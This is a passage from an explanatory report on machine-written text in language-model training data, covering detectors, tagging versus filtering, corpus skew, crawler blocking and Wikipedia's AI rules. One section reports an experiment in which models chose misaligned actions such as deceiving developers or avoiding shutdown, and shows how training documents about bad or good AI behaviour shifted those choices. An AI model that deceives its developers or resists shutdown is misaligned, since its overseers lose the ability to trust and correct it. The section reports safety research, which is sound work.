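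Legal and medical writing is repetitive whoever writes it, which can lead to false positives. When Myakala and colleagues set the threshold from just 15 clean documents, the method wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, medical and encyclopedic text, against a target of 5%. When they calibrated the threshold on a separate set of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every type of text. Most of this text came from templates too, but the result agrees with Open Pangram's record on web pages that a threshold has to be set using enough clean text of the right kind.

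Myakala and colleagues also tried removing the most suspicious pieces of a contaminated collection before training a small model on it. Without any removal, the model had learned the facts in the collection almost perfectly, so removal could hardly improve it. Removing three-quarters of the pieces made the model worse, because some of them contained the facts. The researchers have not yet compared their score with the obvious alternative of running a page detector on every document and averaging the results. Corpus scoring is a sensible idea, but there is very little evidence so far for this version of it. It would probably be most useful for deciding which sources to examine more closely.

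### What corpus builders do

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a post about the dataset of that name, states that its team knows of no foolproof way to detect synthetic text. The team instead counted how often seven words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, among them "delve" and "rich tapestry", appear in each Common Crawl snapshot. Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. These counts can't identify individual machine-written pages, since people also write "delve", but they support a date cut-off around the end of 2022.

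They had also trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on text from each snapshot, and the most recent snapshots gave some of the best results. They concluded that machine text did not seem to do drastic harm in small training runs and might even help, but that the results might differ in larger runs. This is a reasonable conclusion, but the snapshots differ in many other ways, and the team couldn't explain why some did better than others. A later post from Hugging Face reports "no degradation" from AI text already on the web. The 2024 experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, and the share of machine text has grown a great deal since.

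FineWeb therefore has no filter for machine authorship. Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, also seems to have none. The steps Penedo and colleagues list for its web text are filters for language, quality and toxic content, followed by deduplication. DeepSeek does report filtering out mass-produced pages, but its description covers templated text as well as chatbot output and gives no error rates.

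Leaving machine text in was a reasonable choice in 2024, when there was less of it and detectors were worse. The case for testing a filter is stronger now, at least for recent English pages. A builder could train one model on all of those pages and another on only the pages that pass a good detector, then publish the results with the detector's error rates on old pages.

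## Labelling machine-written text instead of removing it

A developer who has run a detector over a corpus can tag the pages it flags instead of dropping them, so that the model learns human and machine pages as different kinds of text. Human pages that the detector flagged by mistake then stay in the corpus. The drawbacks are that the developer pays to train on the machine text and that the model still learns that text's content.

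### How a label enters training

If a short tag comes before each document in pretraining, the model learns what kind of text tends to follow each tag. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this with web addresses in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document, and scored the model only on predicting the document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

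A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. Standard training gave 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding addresses cut the data needed by a third. The one-point gain is small and comes from single training runs, but the method also helped on two other corpora and at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The final phase was essential, because a model trained with addresses throughout scored only 50.3 when used without them.

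Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so addresses evidently help only by showing which documents belong together. A model might therefore learn to treat the pages of a content farm as a group, even if nobody has labelled the farm as machine-written. FineWeb and many other corpora already record each page's address, so this label takes no extra work to create.

### Whether a human or machine tag is detailed enough

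A tag of just "human" or "machine" is much coarser than a web address, and coarse tags have mostly had little effect in pretraining. Gao and colleagues lost about half of the gain when they used only the ending of the address, such as .org.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) separately tested models with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on 60 billion tokens with full URLs gave the same test results as training on 100 billion tokens without them, but the URLs helped only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Quality scores and topic labels gave no clear benefit. Gao and colleagues' two-phase recipe did no better than standard training in this setup, possibly because the data and tests were different.

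*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation for why prompt length matters. In its experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden context from a short prompt, but did as well with a longer one.

A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the quality scores had been too coarse. They had been rounded to whole numbers, which left only three levels, and placing them before the document made no noticeable difference. Scores recorded to one decimal place saved as much training data as web addresses did. A detector's score to one decimal place might therefore make a better tag than a plain "human" or "machine", though none of these experiments tried it.

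Researchers in machine translation have tested marking machine-made sentences with a plain tag. They often make extra training pairs by back-translation, in which a program translates real sentences from the target language into the source language. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), tagging the program's output raised an English–German system's score by 1.88 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. But *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) found no significant gain from a similar tag.

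Knowing which text is machine-made can help even without tags. For translation between Vietnamese and English, *Tag-less Back-Translation* trained a model first on machine-made pairs and then on human ones. It scored 26.83, compared with 25.05 with tags. A developer could use the same order in pretraining, leaving human text until last.

Image developers already label training data by origin. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes an image generator trained on about 700 million images, of which about 115 million were synthetic. Each training prompt states whether the image is a photograph, the output of another image model, an illustration or a synthetic picture of text. This is meant to let the model learn lettering from the synthetic pictures without changing how it draws signs in photographs. The prompts take this information from existing records, so no extra labelling is needed, but the developers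 don't report what difference including it made.

### Tagging compared with filtering

The most direct comparison comes from Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia, in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model grade documents from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, expertise and clarity of explanation, and put a tag from "low" to "high" before each document. They then took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and trained three versions of it further on Crane Math, a collection of mathematical text. The versions used tagged documents from the top tier, the top two tiers and the top three tiers. The team trained each version for one, two, four and eight passes and compared them at the same amount of computation.

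Including the lower tiers improved results on both mathematics tests, and the advantage grew with more computing. With the top tier alone, results got worse after about 10²¹ operations. A model of this size processes at most 22 billion tokens in that many operations, and the whole collection has about 6 billion, so the model had read the best documents several times. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, which means learning the details of particular documents instead of patterns that apply elsewhere.

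The experiment is good evidence against filtering a small collection too strictly, but weaker evidence for tags. Every version used tags, so the extra documents might have helped just as much without them. Every version also excluded the two lowest tiers, which a builder would most want to remove. And the tags recorded the quality of the text, not whether a person or a machine wrote it.

A separate comparison on the full collection suggests that the tags themselves help. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

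| Training | Tag supplied at use | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | Best available choice | 43.9 | 38.9 |
| With tags | None | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| With tags | High | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| With tags | Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| With tags | Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 |
| With tags | Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| With tags | Low | 28.7 | 34.4 |

The best tag for programming tasks was usually "medium-low", not "high". A developer has to find the right tag by testing, and a user who supplies none may lose much of the benefit.

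These five tags were coarse, but they helped far more than the rounded scores that Fan and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues' corpus already excluded low-scoring documents, which left less for a tag to distinguish. Cui and colleagues also saw smaller gains on heavily curated data.

They argue for tagging as a way to raise a model's performance, which they distinguish from suppressing an ability. For suppression, they point to Rathi and Radford (2026), who removed medical text from a training corpus in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

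Whether to label machine-written text or remove it depends on what the developer is worried about. If the text is merely dull or repetitive, a tag may let the model learn something from it without imitating it by default. If the developer doesn't want the model to learn the content at all, the developer has to leave the text out of the training data.

### What a label is worth in theory

*Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) calculates the value of knowing which samples are human. The task is to estimate how often each of a fixed set of items, such as words, occurs in human data. Each round adds a batch of *n* samples, of which a share α is human and the rest are random draws from the previous round's estimate. The estimator keeps all the batches, as in accumulation.

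With labels, the estimator can pick out the human items, so the batch is worth about *n*α human samples. Without labels, it has to work backwards from the mixture. If a word's true frequency is *p* and the previous estimate was *q*, its expected frequency in the batch is

α*p* + (1 − α)*q*

Because α and *q* are known, the estimator can subtract (1 − α)*q* and divide by α to recover *p*. But dividing by α multiplies the random error by 1/α and the variance by 1/α², so the batch is worth only about *n*α² human samples. The table shows the difference for a batch of 1,000,000 items.

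| Human share α | Worth with labels | Worth without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 760,000 | 578,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

If humans wrote a tenth of the text, the estimated frequency of a word that makes up 1% of human text would typically be off by 0.03 percentage points with labels and 0.1 points without them.

These figures hold only up to constant factors, and the estimator requires the value of α even when items are unlabelled. If α never falls below some fixed level, the penalty for lacking labels is at most a constant factor, however many rounds there are. If machine items increase faster than human ones and α falls towards zero, the penalty grows without limit. When α falls very fast, Kanabar and Gastpar cannot determine the penalty's exact size.

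Suppose the batches grow from 1,000 items to 4,000, 9,000 and so on, while the number of human-written items in each grows from 1,000 to 2,000, 3,000 and so on. After 100 rounds, the labelled pool is worth about 5 million human samples and the unlabelled pool about 100,000, a ratio of about 50 that is still rising.

The first row of the table roughly matches the human share of today's crawlable web. Labels would make a batch with that share only about 1.3 times as valuable, so the theoretical case for labelling is modest now. It would become much stronger if machine text kept outpacing human writing.

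The theorem supports recording where text came from, but not necessarily training on the machine-generated part. In this model, the machine items come from an estimate already available to the estimator, so they add no information once it can identify them. Text from a stronger model, or one trained on different data, could contain something new. Kanabar and Gastpar leave open how useful such text would be if it were labelled.

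### Errors, computing costs and unwanted content

Labels will often be wrong, which is a reason to prefer tagging to filtering, at least when the aim is general performance. In the earlier calculation for a million pages, about one in six of the pages that Open Pangram flagged were written by people. A filter would discard those pages. With tagging, the model still reads them, though it learns to associate some human writing with the wrong tag. Machine-written pages that the detector misses stay in the training data under either method.

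Labelling helps less when some labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most common web addresses and marked the rest "unknown", more than a third of the text had no address, and the model performed worse than with full labelling. If a text's origin was not recorded, a detector's estimate can replace the label, as in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025).

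A more serious objection is that tagging takes more computing than filtering. Both require someone to identify the machine text first, but tagging also requires the developer to train on it. If a quarter of the tokens are machine-written, a pass over everything takes a third more computing than a pass over the human text alone. A developer with a fixed amount of computing and plenty of unused human text would probably do better to train on that text instead.

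Tagging machine-written text makes more sense when the alternative is to train on the same documents many times, as in the top-tier version of Crane Math. Even then, a few repeats may be better than machine-written text, as they were in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with children's stories.

Labelling can also take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a topic label for every document, which took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Cui and colleagues reduced the computation needed by tagging only the mathematics and code in a mixed corpus, about 15% of the data. This gave an average score of 53.1, compared with 53.2 for tagging everything and 46.8 for no tags.

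Tagging does not stop a model from learning the tagged content. Gao and colleagues' model still responded to web addresses in the prompt after a final training phase without them. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Anyone who can write the prompt could likewise add the tag for machine text and get output in that style.

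Even if the prompt leaves out the machine-text tag, the model's answers might still repeat false claims from tagged documents. The false documents in *Believe It or Not* had no tags, but the model learned from them even though it could tell that most were synthetic. This suggests that a tag would be weak protection against well-written but false pages, and that developers should leave out the ones they can identify.

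## What filtering removes besides machine-written text

The last premise of the argument for exclusion is that removing machine-written text does more good than harm. Part of the harm is that filters remove some human writing too. A filter can also change the balance of what remains, because it rarely removes the same share of pages from every group of writers, subject and kind of site.

### How a perfect detector can skew a corpus

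Suppose a group of people, perhaps writing in a second language, produces 10% of the pages in a corpus. They use a chatbot to edit 60% of their pages, and everyone else uses one to edit 20% of theirs. Out of every 100 pages, a detector that never makes a mistake removes 6 of the group's pages and 18 of everyone else's. The group wrote 4 of the 76 pages that remain, so its share falls from 10% to 5.3%.

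In general, if a group writes a share *g* of the pages, and a filter removes a share *a* of its pages and a share *b* of everyone else's, the group's new share is

*g*(1 − *a*) / (*g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *b*))

The share stays the same only if *a* and *b* are equal. They may well differ for second-language writers, since Dolezal and colleagues suggest that AI tools help both these writers and people with limited literacy take part online. A crawl doesn't record anyone's first language, so it can't provide the real rates for this group.

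Common Crawl does record the language of each page. The table applies the formula to Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026. It treats the 1.7% of pages whose language is unknown as pages with no English.

| Pages | Share before | Contain machine text | Share after perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 31.6% |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 40.5% |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 26.1% |

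These shifts are much smaller than the one in the example, but each row is an average over hundreds of millions of pages, so larger changes within a row may not show.

A filter that made no mistakes would also remove a larger share of the text from small sites. Machine text is more than twice as common on the least connected sites as on the most connected ones. The least connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Common Crawl already prioritises domains with many incoming links, which makes it less likely to include sites from digitally marginalised communities (Baack 2024, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*). Filtering out machine text would tilt a corpus further towards well-connected sites.

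A builder could avoid some of this skew by removing only fully generated pages. All the pages by the second-language writers in the example would then stay in the training data, since the chatbot only edited them. That seems reasonable because, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, chatbot editing does not make a person's style more like that of generated text.

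### Writers whom detectors misjudge

Detector errors can skew a corpus even if nobody in the group uses a chatbot. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces the results. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. If a group had 10% of the pages and a filter removed half of them but nobody else's, the group's share would again fall to 5.3%.

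Simple wording seems to have caused many of these errors. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were easier than the others for a language model to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so a writer could avoid being wrongly flagged by using a chatbot. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

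Some newer detectors do much better. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as human-written, the false-positive rates were:

| Detectors | Human manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Binoculars, DetectLLM-LRR, DiVeye, BiScope | 0.0% to 0.6% |
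| MAGE, LastDE+, Fast-DetectGPT | 16.7% to 25.2% |
| RADAR, RoBERTa and four simple word-probability measures | 88.3% to 100% |

A detector that flags every manuscript is useless at its default setting, but not necessarily biased against one group. Park and colleagues had no matching manuscripts by native speakers, so they could not measure a gap between native and non-native writers. They could isolate the effect of style, because an editing company supplied each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The paper's tables give slightly different sizes for these changes but the same directions. More fluent English can therefore make a false flag more or less likely, depending on the detector. The study did not test commercial detectors.

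Autistic writers have also reported false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release, and the detector is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. A gap of this size would hardly change a corpus, reducing a group's share from 10% to 9.96%, but it matters much more to a student whose teacher trusts the detector.

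Open Pangram misclassifies bilingual pages often enough to matter for a corpus. On old pages, its false-positive rate was 28.5% for bilingual pages and 4.5% for English-only ones. If those rates still hold, filtering a million pages with the August 2026 mix of languages would remove about 57,000 human-written bilingual pages and 11,000 human-written English-only ones.

### Which writing a quality filter prefers

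A developer who doesn't try to detect machine text will usually still filter for quality, and quality filters have preferences of their own. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse a common design. The builder chooses a small reference collection, such as Wikipedia, and trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. With an ideal classifier, a document's score is

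*s* = *p*ᵣ / (*p*ᵣ + *p*ᵥᵥ)

where *p*ᵣ is the document's probability in the reference collection and *p*ᵥᵥ is its probability on the web. Take a kind of writing that makes up 10% of both. It scores 0.5. Another kind that makes up only 1% of the reference collection but 0.01% of the web scores 0.99. The filter therefore doesn't simply look for typical reference text. It also rewards text for being unlike the rest of the web.

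Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on the highest-scoring documents. Stricter filtering generally improved results on a science test, but it often made the models worse at predicting the reference collection itself. The filter evidently helps by removing junk. But the researchers conclude that its quality scores are closely related to how similar a document is to the reference in style or subject, so a builder who chooses Wikipedia as the reference also affects whose writing is kept.

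Filtering is likely to remove conversational text. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, put YouTube comments through a series of filters modelled on those of IBM and Nvidia, and found that standard filters favour structured, fact-rich text over social talk. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that rules for removing "undesirable" content also disproportionately exclude text from and about minorities.

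Other filters learn from a language model's ratings instead of a reference collection. To build FineWeb-Edu, an "educational" subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama model rate sample pages from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to imitate those ratings and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could raise the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. The rewrite lifted 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, from a score of 2 or below to the pass mark of 3. The average rose in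 all 26 subject areas examined.

The original ratings may be part of the problem. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did, though the researchers had chosen pages on which rewriting made a large difference. Some of the increase in score after rewriting could be deserved, since the Nemotron-CC experiments suggest that clearer organisation can make a page better training material. But a filter that gives encyclopedic prose higher scores will tend to rank a chatbot's account of a subject above a plainly written human one with the same facts.

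Filters that select educational text may already be letting through more chatbot prose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb that scores high enough to pass as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. They did not test why, but an increase in chatbot prose is one plausible explanation. A developer who relies on such a filter to exclude machine-written text could end up with more of it.

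### Losing everything after a certain date

A date cut-off removes whole subjects, regardless of writing style. If a model were trained only on pages from before 2022, its training data would contain nothing about the release of ChatGPT or any other event in almost five years. The model would call the social network X by its old name, Twitter. Its training data would mostly use "hallucination" to mean a medical symptom, so it might misinterpret a user's complaint that a chatbot had hallucinated a court case.

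A corpus of only older pages would also contain slightly more English and fewer long texts than the current web. Visokay and colleagues report that between January 2019 and August 2026, the English-only share of usable pages in Common Crawl fell from 39.0% to 35.9%, and the share with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. These differences are small compared with the loss of all recent events.

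A search tool can supply recent facts, but only if the model uses it when needed. Adding recent text from a few trusted sources would probably help more with new words and new uses of old ones, though the model would mainly learn the writing style of those sources.

Old snapshots contain pages that their owners have since closed to crawlers, which is a clear advantage over new crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages.

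### Sites that block AI crawlers

Site owners can exclude human writing from training before any filter runs. Most do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl generally obeyed it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites in September 2025. About 11% of them, and a quarter of the top thousand, fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data. They also checked 3,668 news outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

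| News outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

If neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets published equal amounts of text, and the outlets that block the crawler were typical of their group, the crawler could collect 2.3 times as much text from right-leaning outlets as from neutral ones, and 1.9 times as much from left-leaning outlets as from neutral ones.

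The political gap seems to have opened after ChatGPT's release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified sites by how often registered Democrats and Republicans had shared them on Twitter. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with a balanced audience blocked Common Crawl, compared with 3.0% of strongly partisan sites. By 2025, 18.5% of balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of partisan ones, and the pattern for Common Crawl was similar.

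The effect on training data is less certain. The share of FineWeb text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, presumably counting only sites with a political rating. Elsewhere the paper reports much larger increases between the years before and after 2023, without explaining the discrepancy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise.

The skew probably affects public corpora more than those of rich companies, which can pay for access to sites that block crawlers. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others. A builder who depends on Common Crawl can't fix the skew by removing machine text, because even a perfect detector can't supply reporting that the crawler never collected.

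### What a model reads about AI

A date cut-off would also remove most of what people have written about chatbots. Some developers might want to remove such text deliberately, in case models learn to misbehave from stories about misbehaving AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this happens by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on at least 550 billion tokens.

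The team trained one of four models on ordinary web text. For the second, it used a list of terms to remove discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main corpus, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. It trained the remaining two models on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

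The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked what an AI assistant would do. Each scenario offered two actions. One was misaligned, meaning it went against what the assistant's developers wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. About two-thirds of the scenarios came from sources such as articles and blog posts, and the team generated the added documents from those. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

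| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50% misaligned, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for the aligned action. The documents about bad behaviour merely removed that preference on the article scenarios, which is much weaker evidence of harm than "51% misaligned" suggests. The documents about good behaviour helped far too much for guessing to explain, and the benefit extended to the textbook scenarios.

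The benefit also persisted after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model whose training included text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

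Removing discussion of AI therefore helped, but adding the right documents, which a language model had written, helped more. A strict rule against machine-written text would have excluded the most useful material in the experiment. The added documents did lower the average score on seven tests of general ability, which was 49% for the ordinary model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one with good examples throughout its training. Adding the examples only near the end of training kept most of the benefit and gave an average of 47%.

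The models were small, and the team trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well in a long task. The ability tests barely cover knowledge of AI, so they can't show how well the filtered model would answer questions about how chatbots work. Even so, the experiment shows that removing a subject from a corpus can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge.

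### What happens if the machine text stays

Keeping machine text also skews a corpus. Dolezal and colleagues compared machine-written and human pages published between 2022 and 2025, scoring how close pairs of pages were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of AI-generated or AI-assisted pages averaged 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 average for other pages. The AI pages were also much more positive in tone, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 against 0.34. If about 35% of new pages are machine-written, keeping them raises the average sentiment score from 0.34 to about 0.47.

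Chatbots may not be responsible for all of this. Machine text is most common on .com sites, and shops and small businesses tend to publish similar, upbeat pages regardless of who writes them. The measure of meaning also reflects a page's subject as much as its opinions. Two pages that recommend the same sofa would count as similar, and so might two pages that disagree about immigration. The result is good evidence that machine-written pages cover a narrower range of content, but weaker evidence that they narrow the range of opinion.

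Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of stylistic variety or factual accuracy as the share of machine text rose, although 83% of Americans in their survey agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing. To test accuracy, they had a language model extract factual claims from the pages and paid 50 people to check them. They then tested whether each trait correlated with the share of machine text across 33 monthly samples. With so few samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. The correlation for similarity of style was 0.24, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss of variety.

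An average error rate also doesn't show whether pages repeat the same error. Suppose 1,000 pages answer a question and 50 of them are wrong. If those 50 all give different answers, the correct answer outnumbers each wrong one by 950 to 1. If one chatbot wrote all 50 and made the same mistake each time, the ratio is 19 to 1. Accuracy is 95% in both cases, but a model is more likely to learn the mistake in the second.

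Tripto and colleagues tested variety in a more controlled way. They collected comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them, and had 35 language models from nine companies comment on the same videos. The human comments varied more in meaning, wording and tone than the models' comments did, and comments from a single model varied least. Changing a model's settings to make its output more random added little variety. Combining up to about 15 models and telling each one what to discuss came closest to human variety, but the researchers had taken the topics from the human comments.

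Variety fell as the number of comments per video grew, and it fell faster for the models than for people. Models from the same company also wrote more alike than models from different companies. This suggests that a small sample of machine text could look varied while a large corpus of it was repetitive, especially if one company's chatbot wrote most of it. However, these comments were written to order, not collected from the live web.

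### Correcting the balance

A builder can filter a corpus and then correct the skew by giving more weight to pages from groups that lost a larger share of their work. In the example of the group that wrote 10% of the pages, 4 of its pages remain for every 72 by everyone else. Counting each of the 4 twice gives 8 out of 80, which restores the group's share to 10%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose a similar adjustment for crawler blocks, with sampling that accounts for which kinds of site refuse access.

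Giving the remaining pages extra weight can't replace what was on the lost ones, and heavy repetition has drawbacks. Weighting also works only for groups that a builder can recognise, such as languages, subjects and types of site. For those groups, the builder could compare the corpus before and after filtering to see whether a filter does more harm than good. Nobody can make that comparison for second-language or autistic writers, because a crawl doesn't identify them. They depend on the builder choosing a detector that rarely flags human text and testing it on their kind of writing before using it.

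## How Wikipedia deletes machine-written text

A page that one dataset builder filters out stays online, where other builders can still collect it, but a publisher can take the page down. Wikipedia's decisions matter more than most publishers' because most pretraining corpora include its articles. Volunteer editors write separate rules for each language edition, and the English edition has adopted four sets on AI text since August 2025.

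### From obvious chatbot text to a general ban

Deleting an English Wikipedia article normally takes about a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors approved a new ground for speedy deletion, which lets an administrator (an editor with extra powers) delete a page immediately. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the reasoning was that if people can generate bogus content quickly, Wikipedia needs "a way to delete it just as quickly".

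The criterion covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that nobody seems to have reviewed, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, an overview by the volunteers who remove AI text. Slashdot's post on the new rule describes three kinds of proof:

- phrases meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- citations of papers that don't exist
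- citations of unrelated work, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

All three are signs that nobody read the page properly before posting it. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that stylistic features such as curly quotation marks or overuse of "moreover" can't be the only basis for deletion. This makes the criterion hard to misuse, but anyone can avoid it by removing the chatbot's opening line and checking the citations. Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes the criterion's conditions as fairly technical and seldom met.

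A short guideline followed on 24 November 2025. Under it, editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but they could still add chatbot-written paragraphs to existing articles.

On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a much broader rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). 404 Media puts the vote at 40 to 2, while other reports put it at 44 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) mentions only that more than 40 editors took part, which fits either count.

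The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a language model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use the suggestions after reviewing them, if the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. The copyediting exception was wider at first. Adair's article of 23 March quotes it as covering "refinements", but the version quoted four days later in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) covers only "basic copyedits". The information page counts fixing punctuation or splitting an overlong sentence as basic copyediting, and anything that needs fundamental rephrasing as rewriting.

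According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, translators who use AI must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. But the program still chooses the wording, so the English edition still accepts some machine-generated text. The ban also doesn't cover template programs such as Lsjbot, so even if editors enforce every rule, a dataset builder can't treat Wikipedia as purely human writing.

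### Removal without checking each edit

The March ban did not settle what to do about the edits that someone had already made with a chatbot. By June 2026, the English edition had a guideline for that as well. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors to undo a series of one person's contributions without reviewing them individually, on three conditions:

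1. Administrators have blocked the person for AI use, the person is inactive, the person has disclosed using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or editors on a noticeboard have agreed that removal is appropriate.
2. If a block is still active, the person is not appealing it and has had time to do so, usually about a week.
3. The contributions match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely AI-generated.

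A note adds that edits made before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to be AI-generated. It would therefore be hard to show that an older edit meets the third condition, though the note doesn't quite exempt such edits.

The definition of inactivity seems too broad. It covers anyone who has made five or fewer edits to articles in the last 30 days, so someone who edits once a week counts as inactive. The waiting period protects only people under a block, yet an occasional editor is probably the least likely to notice a removal in time to object.

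If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, an editor can tag the whole article for deletion. If the tag is still there after five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the article. An editor who removes text or proposes a deletion should link to the discussion that justifies doing so and invite others to restore the text. Anyone who restores it must check all the content against its sources and rework it where needed.

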